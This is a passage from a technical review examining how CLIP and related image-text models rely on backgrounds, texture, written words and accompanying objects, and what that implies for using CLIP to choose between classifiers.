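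Cropping is a more serious complication because it enlarges the animal. If animals are smaller in the hard photographs, some of the 6.5-point improvement comes from enlarging them. Mistakes in the outlines could have the opposite effect, because a segmentation model may cut off part of an animal that blends into its surroundings. That would leave a gap unrelated to CLIP's use of the background.

The same procedure gives clearer evidence of background reliance on images built to have misleading backgrounds. ImageNet-9 sorts objects into nine broad categories, and the version used here pastes each object onto a background from a random category. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. These are the results for CLIP's ViT-L/14:

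| Test | Measure | Original image | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal | gap between easy and hard | 15.0 points | 8.5 points |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | accuracy | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 83.6% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | accuracy | 17.6% | 68.0% |

The starting score on ImageNet-D is low partly because the dataset consists of pictures that several other models had misclassified. Still, the same objects became recognisable in half of all the pictures once the backgrounds were removed.

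The 83.6% on Waterbirds is far above the worst-group accuracy of 34.0% that Yang and colleagues found for a closely related OpenAI model. The wording of the descriptions probably explains much of the difference, because Rubinstein and colleagues, like Ranasinghe and colleagues, gave CLIP the names of individual species. Their ResNet-50 CLIP scored 72.9% on its worst group, so it would choose the bird classifier, unlike the ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues tested. CLIP may match images to "mallard" more accurately than to "waterbird", which also contains the name of the shortcut, "water".

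### Tracing errors to parts of the image

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, left the photographs intact and tried to identify which regions produced each of CLIP's answers. A vision transformer computes a vector for each patch of an image, and their method uses these vectors as follows:

1. Group patches with similar vectors into clusters, which tend to correspond to an object or a type of surface. Their illustrations use seven clusters.
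2. Block the network from using the patches in cluster $k$, and measure how far the image's similarity to the class description falls. If the original similarity is $s$ and the new one is $s_k$, the drop is $\Delta s_k=s-s_k$.
3. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops. This gives each cluster a weight, and the weights form a heat map of the image.
4. Compare the heat map with an outline of the object from a segmentation model, to classify the answer as driven by the foreground or the background.

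When CLIP makes a mistake, they draw the heat map for the wrong class it chose. If the foreground caused the mistake, they ask GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, whether the chosen class and the correct one look alike. This separates confusions between similar things, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, from other errors.

There is good evidence that the heat maps find regions that matter to CLIP. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, starting with those the map ranked highest, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than it did with maps from any other method they compared.

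On CounterAnimal, a ViT-B/16 CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The researchers attributed 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background, and concluded that accuracy drops measure background reliance poorly.

Those two figures must be percentages of the errors, not of the photographs. Agarwal and colleagues also put confusions between similar-looking classes at 60.4% on CounterAnimal, which can't be a share of all photographs because the model misclassified fewer than half of them. As a share of photographs, background-driven errors rise from 2.0% in the easy group (6.23% of 32.1%) to 3.4% in the hard group (7.26% of 46.6%). They are about 70% more common in the hard group, even though they make up a similar share of the errors in both. But they account for only about a tenth of the increase in the error rate (1.4 of 14.5 points).

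Removing the background closed 43% of the gap for ViT-L/14, about four times as much. Both the models and the quantities measured differ. Even when a heat map is concentrated on the animal, the background may still have influenced the answer.

To see why, suppose CLIP labels a photo of a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. Say the animal contributes 0.24 to the "brown bear" similarity and the grass contributes 0.02, for a total of 0.26. For "polar bear", the animal contributes 0.25 and the grass nothing. The heat map for "brown bear" puts 92% of its weight on the animal, so the method would classify the error as foreground-driven. Yet without the grass, "polar bear" would win by 0.25 to 0.24. The method misses this because the heat map explains the similarity to only one description, while CLIP's answer depends on the difference between the two similarities.

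Blocking one cluster at a time can also miss a background that spans several clusters. If water, rocks and spray all suggest the same bird, removing any one of them leaves the other two, so each may appear unimportant. Because of these problems, a tenth probably underestimates the background's share.

Accuracy also doesn't show when CLIP reaches a correct answer through the background. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, mainly from the water. In CounterAnimal this counts as a success. In a disagreement set, where the background points to the wrong class, relying on the background would make CLIP vote for the wrong classifier.

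### Changing the background

Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, in which the same object appears against many backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and household objects. They used Emu2, a generative model that edits images, to redraw each photograph with 20 different backgrounds, such as a desert, a living room, a beach and a railway track. They told the model to change only the background.

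CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 images than on the original photographs. The drop varied widely by class, from little or none for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points each for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

CLIP's wrong answers often matched the new setting. When the object was in front of a railway track, CLIP's most frequent answers included "bullet train" and "freight car". Neither is among COVAR's 33 classes, so both were always wrong. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy alone, because the background predicts which mistake CLIP will make. Such mistakes can also reverse a selector's choice if one of the candidates has learned to recognise railway tracks instead of trains.

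The size of the average drop is less certain, because COVAR compares edited images with unedited ones. Emu2 may have blurred the subject or changed its outline or texture while redrawing the background, and any resulting loss counts towards the 23.78 points. Uneven results across classes don't rule this out, since Emu2 may edit images of warplanes better than images of slugs.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of multimodal language models, uses a stricter measure:

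$$R=P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{misleading edit})-P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{matched control edit})$$

The control edit should disturb the image as much as the first edit without suggesting a wrong answer. For example, to measure reliance on scene context, the paper erases an object and leaves the things that usually accompany it. A model that answers that the object is present has relied on the object's surroundings. The control uses the same edited image with a question about an unrelated object that is also absent. An equivalent control for COVAR would use Emu2 to redraw each object's usual background, so that Emu2 had edited both sets of images.

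Li's experiment shows that this precaution matters even for simple cutting and pasting. Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, which should make no difference, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. This excluded 6 of the 20 classifiers on the new photographs.

Agarwal and colleagues also altered each COVAR image in other ways, such as flipping, rotating and cropping it, for a total of 396,000 images. Background-driven errors increased most when they shrank the object by generating extra scenery around the picture. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, while the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Background-driven errors therefore rose from 7.5% to 25.4% of all images. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant beside a railway track at its original size but called a smaller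 version a freight car.

This may be partly because the object took up fewer pixels. Agarwal and colleagues enlarged the scene by up to eight times. If that factor applies to both width and height, the whole original picture is only 28 pixels wide and high in a 224-pixel image at the greatest enlargement, which is less than two of ViT-B/16's patches in each direction. Their attribution method also becomes less reliable at that size, because a cluster containing the object may consist mostly of its surroundings. Whether CLIP prefers the background or gets little information from the object, a disagreement set full of distant animals is likely to have a lower $q$ than one full of close-ups.

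### Newer image encoders

COVAR includes SigLIP and its 2025 update, SigLIP2. SigLIP is a successor to CLIP that is trained by scoring each image-text pair separately instead of ranking it against the others in the batch. The table shows Agarwal and colleagues' results converted to shares of all images.

| Encoder | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors, share of images | Accuracy, object also shrunk | Background-driven errors, share of images |
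|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 21.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.5% | 7.0% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 7.1% | 36.4% | 25.0% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 9.3% | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 16.3% | 25.6% | 34.0% |

The SigLIP2 models with smaller patches are more accurate than OpenAI's, but they make about as many background-driven errors. Most of their advantage comes from making fewer mistakes of other kinds.

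*LeVLJEPA* (July 2026) includes the kind of control that COVAR lacks. It compares three ways of training an image encoder on captioned web images: CLIP's contrastive loss, SigLIP's loss, and a new method that doesn't use mismatched pairs. All three encoders use the ViT-B/16 architecture and the same training data. The paper trains a linear classifier on each encoder's output for the original ImageNet-9 images, then tests it on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images. In one test set the background comes from an image of the same class, and in the other it comes from an image of a random class. Both sets involve pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a background that suggests the wrong class.

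| Training method | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 points |
| SigLIP's loss | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 points |

LeVLJEPA's accuracy drops the least of the three when measured from the original images. After the effect of pasting is removed, it has no advantage over SigLIP's loss, and misleading backgrounds lower accuracy by 11 or 12 points for all three encoders. These results come from a classifier trained on each encoder's output. That classifier could have learned from the original images to use the background, so a zero-shot selector using the same encoder might do better or worse.

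The clearest evidence that CLIP can favor the background over the subject comes from human action recognition. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 and SigLIP2 on videos that combine a person performing one action with the setting of another. Each model received the middle frame and chose among 400 action names. CLIP chose the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the background's action in 15.07%, and SigLIP2 gave similar results. When the background came from videos of people presenting weather forecasts, 89.09% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast" and 3.64% matched the person's action.

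Actions are especially difficult because one still frame may not show what a person is doing, and many actions have a characteristic setting. But these figures directly measure how CLIP would vote as a selector. If one candidate recognised actions perfectly and the other recognised settings perfectly, CLIP would agree with the first on 4.32% of the frames and with the second on 15.07%. Although it would agree with neither on most frames, a vote over 1,000 independent frames would still choose the wrong classifier more than 99% of the time.

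## Does CLIP also rely on texture, written words and accompanying objects?

CLIP relies on all three, but to different degrees. When shape and texture conflict, it usually classifies by shape, so texture alone is unlikely to reverse a selector's choice. Written words can reverse it, because OpenAI's CLIP models tend to name the word on a sticky note instead of the object beside it. Accompanying objects matter a great deal for a few classes, though there is less evidence for this. CLIP also makes some mistakes because a class description is ambiguous, a cause that can't affect a classifier trained only on images and labels.

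### Texture

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard test, called cue conflict, in 2019. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A model that answers "cat" has gone by the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has gone by the texture. The test has 1,280 images from 16 everyday classes, 80 of which are normally left out because their shape and texture come from the same class. The result is a percentage called shape bias:

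$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers}+\text{texture answers}}$$

Shape bias is the share of answers that match an object's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that match neither. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues report a shape bias of 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about 60% for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 96% for people. Most of the multimodal language models they tested scored higher than CLIP. On multiple-choice questions, these models ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%.

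If one candidate classifier recognises shapes perfectly and the other recognises textures perfectly, the shape classifier's share of the selector's votes equals the selector's shape bias. CLIP's ViT-L/14 would therefore choose the shape classifier by about 60 votes to 40.

The wording of the question can change this result for a multimodal language model. Gavrikov and colleagues found that asking for the shape in an image often made little difference, because the models already tended to answer by shape. Asking for the texture had more effect. They also had a language model write prompts over several rounds, telling it the shape bias and accuracy each prompt produced. Across all the prompts, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%. At 49%, it would narrowly choose the texture classifier. The search used the test images, so these prompts may have less effect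 on other images.

A model's confidence is a poor indicator that an image's shape and texture cues conflict. The models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could inspect assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape class and the texture class were the two most probable answers on only 17.7% of images.

Researchers dispute how much cue conflict reveals about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, and carries over colour and fragments of shape. They also point out that people in the original experiment chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

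They instead removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, and suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. A ResNet-50 trained in the basic way kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed but only 28% with the pieces shuffled, so it depended far more on local shape than on texture. A CLIP vision transformer kept 95% and 76% respectively, close to people's 98% and 76%.

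Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with captions may explain why CLIP comes so close to people. But DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet without captions, kept 93% and 73%, so captions can explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage over the ResNet-50. The CLIP model they tested was probably also fine-tuned on ImageNet, since its listed size matches a transformer with a 1,000-class output layer. A zero-shot selector might therefore behave differently.

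*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that people often disagree about what the textures in the old test are. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that present shape and texture separately, and agreement on those textures was 0.80. To score a model, they average $1/r$ for each cue, where $r$ is the rank the model gives the correct class among all its classes, and compare the two averages. The new test detected a statistically significant preference for shape in all three OpenCLIP models they tested, while the old test detected it in only one. The texture preference of an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.49 on the new test, which is almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old one.

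Some of these objections matter less for a selector. Kim and colleagues criticise cue conflict for limiting the possible answers, but a selector's answers are limited too. Burgert and colleagues criticise it for measuring which cue a model follows instead of how much the model needs each one, but a selector's vote depends on which cue it follows. The objections to the images still apply. In most photographs an object's texture covers only the object, so a test that spreads it over the whole frame may understate how often CLIP would go by shape.

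Texture can also be part of the intended concept. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers of aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than classifiers of ordinary photographs did, probably because repeated patterns largely define classes such as fields and residential areas. A selector that strongly favored shape could make the wrong choice for such images.

### Written words

Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that sticking a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP identify the object as whatever was written on it, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of similar attacks on household robots. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and the words in a photograph of a shop sign or a book cover often appear in the caption too, so reading them is an easy way to make the match. CLIP learns to place a picture of the word "taxi" near the text "taxi",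 much as it does a picture of a taxi.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) illustrates CLIP's reliance on written words with an experiment that used CLIP to guide an image generator towards pictures matching a given prompt. For "peas", "corn" and "flower", the resulting pictures contained the written words. *Less is More* (2023) removed or blurred the text in CLIP's training images and reports that this made CLIP more robust.

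*Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between regions of an image. These heads are in the second half of CLIP's image encoder and pass information about written words to the vector that represents the whole image. Switching them off improved performance by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary version by less than 1%. The words therefore affect CLIP's answers through a pathway largely separate from the one it uses to recognise objects.

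For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs include 660 different objects and 206 words or phrases. Each model chose between the object's name and the word on the note. The researchers then covered the writing with the colour of the note and repeated the test, which isolates the effect of the word because nothing else in the photograph changes.

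| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ResNet-50 | 97.76% | 36.61% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.14% | 40.14% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.22% | 33.85% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.71% | 69.16% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 81.40% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 98.97% | 84.85% |
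| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder scores 33.85% on its own, but the largest of the LLaVA models, which all use this encoder, scores 84.85%. The encoder's output must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the object, even when the written word dominates CLIP's own answer.

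Accuracy with the word visible also depends heavily on the training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on ten datasets and found accuracies from 68.39% to 91.82%. A model trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.72%, while one trained on the part of that collection that an existing CLIP model had rated as well matched to its captions scored 71.15%. Such a filter may favour pictures that have their captions written on them.

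The last column of the table would be the agreement rate, $q$, if one candidate recognised the objects and the other went by the words. All three OpenAI models would choose the wrong one. In most disagreement sets, though, only some images will contain a word that names the wrong class. If a share $t$ of them do, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 performs as it did here, then

$$q=0.991\,(1-t)+0.401\,t$$

and the vote goes wrong only when $t$ exceeds 83%. The threshold is lower if the selector also has trouble with the images that contain no text. For a selector that gets 65% of those right, it is about 60%.

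A candidate classifier can share this shortcut only if its training images contained the text. For example, museum photographs of stuffed birds might include a card printed "waterbird" or "landbird". A classifier could learn what each card looks like without knowing any language, and if someone swapped the cards, it would make the same mistakes as a selector that read them. But if a classifier has never seen the word "taxi", a handwritten note saying "taxi" might cause an error but wouldn't make it more likely to answer "taxi" in particular.

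### Accompanying objects

The baby pacifiers that Yang and colleagues studied in 2023 are the best-known example of CLIP relying on an accompanying object. They used a detector to find objects in ImageNet photographs, such as a hand or a can, that are not themselves ImageNet classes. For each class and each detected object $s$, they measured the difference

$$\delta=\text{accuracy when } s \text{ is present}-\text{accuracy when } s \text{ is absent}$$

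and then judged by eye which of the largest differences were shortcuts. A person has to make that judgement because some attributes belong to the class. CLIP may do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, for example, but yellow is a normal feature of many taxis. These are the shortcuts they list for OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP:

| Class | Accompanying object | Class it is confused with | Difference in accuracy |
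|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | baby | water bottle | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | can | letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | hand | pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | ring | padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | pencil | pencil case | 8.4 points |

As with CounterAnimal, these results come from a search for large differences, so they are not typical of CLIP, and chance may have enlarged some of them. The pacifier result also varies. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues give a difference of 69.1 points, and on ImageNet's validation images the difference is 69.2 points, with 30.8% accuracy when there is no baby. The validation test is very small, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and 30.8% is possible only if 13, 26 or 39 of them had no baby.

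The comparison is also less controlled than the sticky-note comparison, because Yang and colleagues used different photographs instead of removing the baby from the same ones. Pacifiers without babies may appear more often in close-ups or in packaging. But heat maps of the image regions that influenced CLIP's answers highlighted babies' faces, and a difference of more than 60 points is hard to explain by framing alone.

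If one candidate had learned to recognise pacifiers and the other had learned to recognise babies, photographs of pacifiers alone would be conflict images, and this CLIP model would probably get most of them wrong. The disagreement set would also contain photographs of babies without pacifiers, such as a baby with a water bottle. Yang and colleagues did not measure accuracy on those separately, so their results don't determine which candidate CLIP would select.

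### Searching CLIP for unexpected cues

All these tests start with a cue that someone already suspects or a detector can name. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead searched CLIP's internal representation for anything that contributed unexpectedly to its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a few reusable components:

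$$\mathbf{x}\approx \mathbf{b}+\sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $a_i$ is how active it is in the image, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. There are 30,000 components, at most 64 of which are active in any one image. Many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as clip art, watermarks or car logos. The search has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each component contributes to the match $y$ between an image and a class description. Ideally this is the fall in $y$ when the component is switched off. To avoid recalculating $y$ for every component, the method approximates the fall by multiplying the component's activity by the slope of $y$, so that $R_j\approx a_j\,\partial y/\partial a_j$.
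2. For each ImageNet class, calculate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each component's contribution over about 200 images of the class.
3. Find images from other classes that nevertheless match the description strongly, and flag any component whose contribution is more than three standard deviations above its usual level, so that $(R_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j>3$.
4. Have a person inspect the flagged components.

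For example, a component that responds to construction machinery might contribute little to the match between the description "crane" and a photograph of the bird, but a lot when the photograph shows the machine. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the components with the highest estimated contributions, the match fell faster than when they chose components by activity alone, which suggests that the estimates identify what CLIP uses.

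They report more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: words with several meanings, such as "crane"; compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"; text in the image; and spurious visual cues. They used two scores to measure how badly each case affected a model. The "spurious AUC" is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class matches the description better than a randomly chosen misleading image. The "valid AUC" is the same probability, but compared with images from unrelated classes. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model with a high valid AUC and a low spurious AUC recognises the class in general but confuses it with the misleading images.

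Dreyer and colleagues then compared CLIP's zero-shot matching of images to descriptions with simple linear classifiers that they trained on CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet labels. Zero-shot matching was more robust to the spurious visual cues, but clearly worse when descriptions were ambiguous or the image contained text.

Each set of cases is probably biased against one kind of classifier. For the visual cues, the test includes 50 artefacts from an earlier search for harmful shortcuts in ImageNet, which are likely to cause errors in any model trained on ImageNet labels. The new cases came from a search for images that fooled a CLIP model. The comparison therefore shows that the two kinds of classifier have different weaknesses, but not how common those weaknesses are in ordinary images.

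A classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors can learn from its training labels to use information in those vectors as a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the output of a CLIP model specialised in skin images. It learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a spot was not melanoma. When they added red to the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other spots rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Using a text description such as "melanoma" instead of training a classifier would avoid learning this association from the labels, although CLIP might have learned it from captions.

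### Which of these mistakes can a candidate share?

Changing the description helps separate the causes. Dreyer and colleagues replaced short class names with ImageNet's fuller ones and averaged over phrases such as "an image of a ...". The table shows how much this changed the spurious AUC, with standard errors.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in spurious AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
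| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Better descriptions reduced the first three kinds of failure but had no measurable effect on the last, visual shortcuts. The first three come from ambiguity in the description, which clearer wording can remove, whereas a visual shortcut comes from how the model represents the image.

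An ordinary image classifier never processes the description. Its training labels are effectively numbers, so it can't confuse two meanings of "crane" or respond to the "Egyptian" in "Egyptian cat". It can learn the visual cues and the look of a word that appeared repeatedly in its training images, but it can't interpret a new word.

Description errors still lose votes, but they usually can't reverse the choice alone when the two conflict groups count equally. If an unclear description makes CLIP choose one class almost every time, $q$ will be close to one half, as it is for a selector that always answers "landbird". A shared background shortcut is more damaging because it makes CLIP wrong in both groups, which can push $q$ well below one half.

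The exception is a compound noun that names the shortcut, such as "waterbird". If CLIP responds to the "water" in the word, it will make the same mistakes as a classifier that learned to rely on the background from its training labels, though for a different reason.

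## Why does training on web captions teach shortcuts, and does scale remove them?

CLIP learns shortcuts because web captions usually name the main object in a photograph, and photographs usually show objects in their normal surroundings. Most pictures captioned "polar bear" contain snow, so snow helps CLIP match the picture to its caption. Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't change that pattern. Larger models make fewer mistakes on images with unusual backgrounds, but also on ordinary images, and the evidence that they rely less on shortcuts is mixed.

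### How a caption teaches a background

When CLIP matches a photograph of a polar bear on snow to its caption, the snow rules out captions about kitchens and shoes, and the bear rules out captions about ski slopes, so the contrastive loss rewards CLIP for using both. CLIP can learn that the words "polar bear" refer to the animal only from photographs that separate the two, such as one of a polar bear on grass.

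*SAGE* (2025), a paper on choosing prompts to reduce such biases, applies this reasoning to birds. If most landbird photographs show land, CLIP may learn to match "a photo of a landbird" to the land instead of the bird. Web captions seldom correct this because, as *SuperCLIP* (2025) points out, they are often short, ambiguous and badly structured.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether CLIP's accuracy depends on which words appear together in its training captions. They used the captions of LAION-400M and scored each pair of words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

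$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they should appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they appear together in 0.1%, that is 10 times the chance rate, so the PMI is $\log 10$. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies distinguishes pairs that seldom occur together from pairs that are rare only because one of the words is rare.

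Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to identify the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. They report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy. This must be between averages over many images, because single answers are either right or wrong and a 14-point gap couldn't produce such a high correlation. The size of the trend is therefore given by the 14-point gap, since the correlation shows only that the trend is regular.

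The image generator may draw unusual combinations of objects less clearly, which would also lower accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore pasted a small picture of a second object onto real ImageNet photographs, and still found a gap of 10 points. This is good evidence that CLIP has more trouble recognising an object when it appears with an unusual second object, but weaker evidence about a selector's choice, because it doesn't show which wrong answers CLIP gives.

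The pattern carries over to LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images rose with the PMI of the words in the question and answer. It also tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, regardless of the correct answer.

### A theorem about one object and one background

Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of CLIP will learn a strong enough shortcut. In their model, each image has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two features:

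$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_{\text{spu}}\,a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2)$$

The invariant feature $z_{\text{inv}}$ represents the object, and the spurious feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ represents the background. The background suggests the label $a$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_{\text{spu}}$ and $-y$ otherwise. Both features determine the image and its caption. Two linear encoders, one for images and one for text, learn from these pairs using a simplified contrastive loss.

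The theorem requires $p_{\text{spu}}$ to be close to 1, so that the background nearly always matches the label. It also requires the background to vary less than the object ($\sigma_{\text{spu}}<\sigma_{\text{inv}}$) and to give a strong signal ($\mu_{\text{spu}}\ge(\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2)/2$). The error rate on conflict images, where $a\ne y$, is then at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, minus a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

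$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+2-2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}}}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2)^2\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2+(2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}}-1)^2\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_{\text{inv}}=1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}=0.5$, $\mu_{\text{spu}}=2$ and $p_{\text{spu}}$ is near 1. The numerator is $1+2-4=-1$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{4+2.25}=2.5$, so $\kappa_1=-0.4$ and the model would mislabel at least about 66% of conflict images. As a selector, it would choose the background classifier. A companion formula gives the model's accuracy as about 98% or more when the background agrees with the object, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem.

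The published formula seems to contain a slip. The encoders learn the covariance between the two features, which is $\mu_{\text{spu}}(2p_{\text{spu}}-1)$ according to the definitions, but the proof uses $2\mu_{\text{spu}}p_{\text{spu}}-1$. The two expressions are equal only when $\mu_{\text{spu}}=1$. Redoing the calculation from the definitions, with descriptions that mention only the object, gives an error rate of 0.81 instead of 0.66. The conclusion still holds because the corrected error rate also exceeds one half under the theorem's conditions. For the values above, both versions give an error rate above one half when $p_{\text{spu}}$ exceeds 0.75.

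Real CLIP differs from this model in important ways. Its encoders are deep networks, and its images contain many features. The simplified loss also gives weight to a cue that varies with the caption, even if the object already supplies the same information, whereas a model trained with CLIP's actual loss could learn to discount a redundant cue.

The near-perfect correlation is another strong assumption. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a collection of web images, for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. For 36 of the 44 animals in their table, the more common background was the one on which CLIP recognises the animal better, but often by a small margin. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Arctic foxes appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times, although CLIP recognises them better on snow. Their coat, which is white in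 winter and brown in summer, may explain this difference better than the background does.

The simplified setup comes from *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). That paper is more favourable to CLIP, arguing that the contrastive loss and detailed captions both contribute to its robustness. Wang and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this because it covers only the case where the background is prominent and almost always matches the label. But more detailed captions don't always help. *SuperCLIP* describes an earlier experiment in which CLIP's performance fell when its training captions were replaced entirely with richer ones written by a multimodal language model.

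### Fine-tuning CLIP on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues also tested whether real CLIP models pick up a new shortcut. They built a dataset, ColoredCOCO, with nine object classes on plain coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of each class's images had that class's own background colour, and the rest had ten other colours. In the shifted test, each object appeared on the colours linked to the other eight classes.

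They fine-tuned two OpenAI models with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and its background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the image encoders with ordinary class labels.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.67% | 68.33% |
| ResNet-50 | captions naming the object | 95.67% | 0.78% |
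| ResNet-50 | captions naming object and colour | 94.11% | 0.22% |
| ResNet-50 | class labels | 94.44% | 5.33% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.11% | 71.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | captions naming the object | 97.89% | 21.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | captions naming object and colour | 97.11% | 1.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | class labels | 94.78% | 1.33% |

Most of the fine-tuned models scored far below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, because they had learned to answer with the class that matched the colour. Naming the colour in the caption didn't help, and for the ViT-B/16 it removed the little robustness that remained with the other captions. The simplified model may explain this. In that model, a caption that names the colour gives it its own words, but the colour still varies with the object's name.

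Wang and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the usual colours, which may have favoured models that used the colour. Even so, the untuned models lost less than two points when the colours changed, because nothing in their web training had linked these colours to these objects. This is encouraging for zero-shot selectors because it means CLIP can judge classifiers that learned an artificial shortcut, provided nobody first fine-tunes CLIP on the data containing that shortcut.

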